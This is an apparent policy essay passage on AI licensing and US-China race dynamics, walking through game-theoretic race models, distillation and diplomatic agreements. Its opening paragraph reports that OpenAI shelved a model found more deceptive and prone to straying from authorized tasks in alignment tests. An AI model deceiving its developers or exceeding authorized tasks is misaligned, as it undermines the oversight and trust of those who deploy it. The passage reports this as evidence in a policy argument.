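The longest delay to an American frontier model in 2026 came from its developer, not a regulator. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI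 never released it, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a better model from OpenAI, compared with 12 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Fable 5. A 30-day government review alongside OpenAI's own checks would have added little or nothing to GPT-6.1's delay, but it could have added up to 30 days for a company that had skipped those checks.

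An opponent of licensing could reasonably argue that OpenAI's decision shows companies will hold back a bad model without a law. But OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution after the Hugging Face attack, and the competitors best placed to profit from a month's delay were other American companies.

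## What models of technology races predict

Two of the argument's premises are that China would keep its pace if American developers slowed down, and that coming second would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. Nobody has observed either situation. Game theorists have studied both in models where rivals give up caution for speed. The models can't predict what Beijing will do, but they show what must be true for the premises to hold.

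### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

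A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The sixth premise amounts to a claim that e is high.

Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when

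s = Δ / e

The leader can take precautions up to that level without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would reduce that chance to 20%, while doubling enmity to 1 instead would raise it to 80%.

The model extends to a law that binds only one country. In this table, America has a lead of 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and China responds in its own interest.

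| Required safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to America | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | America | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 for America only | China | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 for America only | China | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 for both | America | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

If an American rule requires a safety level of 0.6, China cuts its own to just under 0.4 and wins. America gives away the lead and the danger is no lower, which is what opponents of licensing fear. If the rule requires complete safety, China can win while still being fairly careful, and America does as well as it did by racing. With a lead of only 0.1, America's payoff would be higher under the complete-safety rule (0.45) than from racing (0.2). But if enmity were 1, a Chinese victory would be worth nothing to America, so any rule that lost the race would be a mistake.

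The formula also implies that the leader can take every precaution and still win if the precautions take no longer than its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a four-month lead and enmity of 0.5, the limit is eight months. The limit is longer than the lead because the follower also fears a disaster and spends time on its own precautions. If Chinese developers thought AI was harmless and took no precautions, the limit would fall to four months.

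Armstrong and his co-authors also found that a race usually becomes more dangerous when it has more teams, or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If enmity is 1 and the gap in capability between teams can be as large as the lead a team gives up by being completely safe, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and a 67% chance when everyone knows them all. With five teams and full information, the chance is 83%. American companies race one another as well as China, so a licensing requirement for all of those companies would remove some of the pressure to skimp on safety.

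### When a rule helps everyone

In the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developers copy whoever is doing best. Careful ones move at speed 1 and careless ones at a higher speed v, but a careless developer has a probability p of losing everything it has gained. In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, everyone is better off being careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

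p > 1 − 1/v

Carelessness still spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is below 33%, a safety rule only delays the benefits, and when p is above 78%, developers are careful without one. Between the two thresholds, all developers would be better off being careful but end up careless, so a rule helps them.

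Under the lower threshold, the risk needed to justify precautions depends on how much they slow research, the subject of the earlier dispute. If precautions slow development by 5%, they are worth taking when skipping them carries more than a 5% risk of ruin. If they slow it by 20%, the risk has to exceed 20%.

In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and careful developers tend to do well, including some who are careful only as long as their rivals are. Han and colleagues find that regulators may then need to encourage risk-taking, because strict monitoring can prevent risks that would have benefited society. Strict licensing could therefore do harm if no decisive prize is near.

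The rules in this model apply to every developer. In a short race, a country that is careful loses to a rival that isn't. The results therefore support a common rule for American companies, or an agreement with China, better than they support American restraint alone.

### Leaders who wait and followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control it. Two states gain knowledge over time, and the one that is behind can still win. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Once it has mastered the technology, it can deploy without risk.

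In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states take that risk. Between 17% and 20%, the follower may be willing to wait while the leader deploys a weaker version. Above 20%, the leader waits too, because it expects both sides to be cautious if the follower catches up, so it would lose little by giving up its lead. When enmity is 0.6, the leader keeps deploying the weaker version however high the risk.

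A safety-minded leader should therefore slow down when the danger is large, enmity is moderate and it has reason to trust a rival that catches up. But a modest improvement in safety can undermine this restraint. If research cut the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would start to gamble, and the overall danger could rise.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a longer lead isn't always safer. If enmity is high and the follower has a fair chance of winning with less advanced technology, the follower takes more risks while it is behind than after it catches up. Chinese developers could fit that description, since they have capable models and are only a few months behind. If they do, chip controls might make them more reckless by keeping them just behind, but not if the controls kept them far behind.

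The models disagree about long leads partly because they make different assumptions about how surely the better performer wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made this a variable, m. A state whose performance, after subtracting safety, is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. Races with a high m are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. The exception is when m is very high.

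| Model | Who wins | Whom an accident harms | What favours caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Always the highest score | Everyone | A long lead or low enmity |
| Han and colleagues | The fastest developer | The careless developer, or all racers in a variant | A risk larger than the time saved |
| Stafford and colleagues | Either state, though powerful versions improve the odds | Both states | High danger and moderate enmity |
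| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Either state, with odds that depend on performance | Everyone | Small leads that settle little |

Nobody has measured enmity or the other quantities for real AI developers, so the percentages are illustrations. The prize for finishing first is also an assumption of the models.

### Whether there is a race to win

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that no country won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has all three. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks. When America built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes, and he likewise expects a country two years behind in AI to have slightly worse AI.

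Alexander's main exception is a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But the AI's developers would have no time to correct its faults, and everyone he knows who expects a fast takeoff also expects a disaster. He objects to people who dismiss the danger by saying that AI is an ordinary technology and then refuse any delay by saying that America must win.

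If AI is an ordinary technology, the models treat enmity as low, which leaves the leader plenty of time for precautions. A fast takeoff brings a large prize but also a high risk of disaster. The sixth premise requires a large prize and a low risk, and Alexander is right that few of the familiar scenarios have both.

Alexander concedes that better AI could change the outcome of a badly timed war, and a few months' advantage in hacking could matter even if AI never escaped anyone's control. His history also understates how much technology can shift economic power. By Jeffrey Ding's account, the spread of machine production helped change which country was strongest.

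### Harm at home and harm everywhere

Sunstein supports his case for acting without China by comparing it with climate policy. Many people said that cutting American emissions was pointless until China acted. He answers that the cuts also remove pollutants that kill Americans, reduce climate damage in America whatever other countries do, and may encourage those countries to follow.

His proposed AI regulatory commission would work roughly as the Federal Trade Commission does, building on existing laws, such as those against fraud or trespass, and going somewhat further. He adds that its rules must not endanger American interests. For example, a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it held back the AI that defends against them.

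Matt Reardon replies that emissions do gradual harm that scientists understand fairly well. AI might instead have a threshold beyond which the winner takes all, along with a small chance that the same work ruins everyone.

Even when an accident in either country would harm everyone, one country can reduce the risk by regulating alone. Suppose America and China each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster. The combined risk is 19%, and an American rule that halves America's chance reduces it to 14.5%. If China then takes more risks because it sees a chance to win, and its chance of causing a disaster rises to 15%, the combined risk returns to just over 19%. The case for regulating alone therefore depends on how China responds.

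### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. This contradicts the fourth premise. The comparison is accurate if Chinese developers progress mainly by learning from American work.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let a be the American pace, g the pace that Chinese developers could manage alone, and k the share of the gap that they close each month by copying. China's pace is then g + k × gap, and the lead in months settles at

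(1 − g / a) / k

Suppose g, the pace Chinese developers could manage alone, is 40% of the normal American pace, and the American lead is four months. A three-month wait before each six-month generation of models would cut the American pace by a third. If China's pace were fixed, this would eventually erase the lead. With copying, the lead would shrink to about 2.7 months and stay there, because Chinese developers have less to copy as the lead narrows. But if they could manage 80% of the normal American pace alone, the same wait would let them overtake. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would pass them in about six months even with g at 40%.

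Nobody has a good estimate of g. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese developers rely on distillation because they have only about a tenth of America's computing power, which suggests that g is low. *America First*, a blog post, concludes that developers who depend on frontier models may not be able to take the lead when those models stop improving. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a speaker notes that part of the training process can't be distilled and that China still relies heavily on American computing power for it.

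Other evidence, including the limits of distillation, suggests that g is higher. Chan told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at a leading AI conference in 2022. They could continue their work without new American models, though more slowly at first. The water-skier comparison is therefore reasonable for a modest American slowdown but misleading for a long halt.

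American policy may also make Chinese developers less dependent on American models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum, bills in Congress and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop distillation, which it defends as a widely accepted technique. If the crackdown works, it should lengthen the American lead at first. But once Chinese developers depend less on American models, a later American slowdown would do less to slow them.

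### Whether China would reciprocate

In the models, the safest outcome is for both countries to take precautions. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their published statements match almost word for word, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments would speed up work on military crisis communications.

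These are agreements to talk, and the terms both governments published do not commit either of them to slow development, test models or admit inspectors. An incident channel could still reduce the danger if it kept one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The two leaders also confirmed plans to meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

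Chinese officials have asked in general terms for international rules. At the UN Security Council in September, Ambassador Fu Cong called for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Trump told the UN that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. These statements make China look more willing than America to accept common rules, but endorsing a framework that nobody has written yet commits China to little.

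Beijing is much less receptive to American proposals to slow down together. When Amodei said that democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, a foreign ministry spokesman accused him of fear-mongering. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not be used to lock in an existing advantage. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China.

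Li Yuhua argues in a commentary on Huxiu that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, American industry standards could become the international template and restrict China's ability to catch up. Li calls the invitation to slow down a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history that was a trap.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if there is no deal. A threat might help because China could otherwise gain by refusing to sign. In the worked example of the race, China gets 0.2 from an unrestrained race and 0.5 from an agreement under which both countries are completely safe and America wins, so it should prefer the agreement. But if it expects America to adopt complete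 safety alone, it can get 0.8 by refusing to sign.

Sunstein hopes that American rules would encourage other countries to act, but in this example China would have no reason to agree if America adopted strict rules first. Washington could avoid this by making its strictest rules conditional on Chinese ones. Each country would also have to believe that the other was complying, since one that cheated could win the race.

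Reviews before release would be easier for both countries to adopt than limits on training. China already requires approval before a chatbot is released to its public, so a shared review would mean adding tests for catastrophic risks to its existing procedure. A shared limit on training would require inspections inside both countries' data centres, which neither government has offered.
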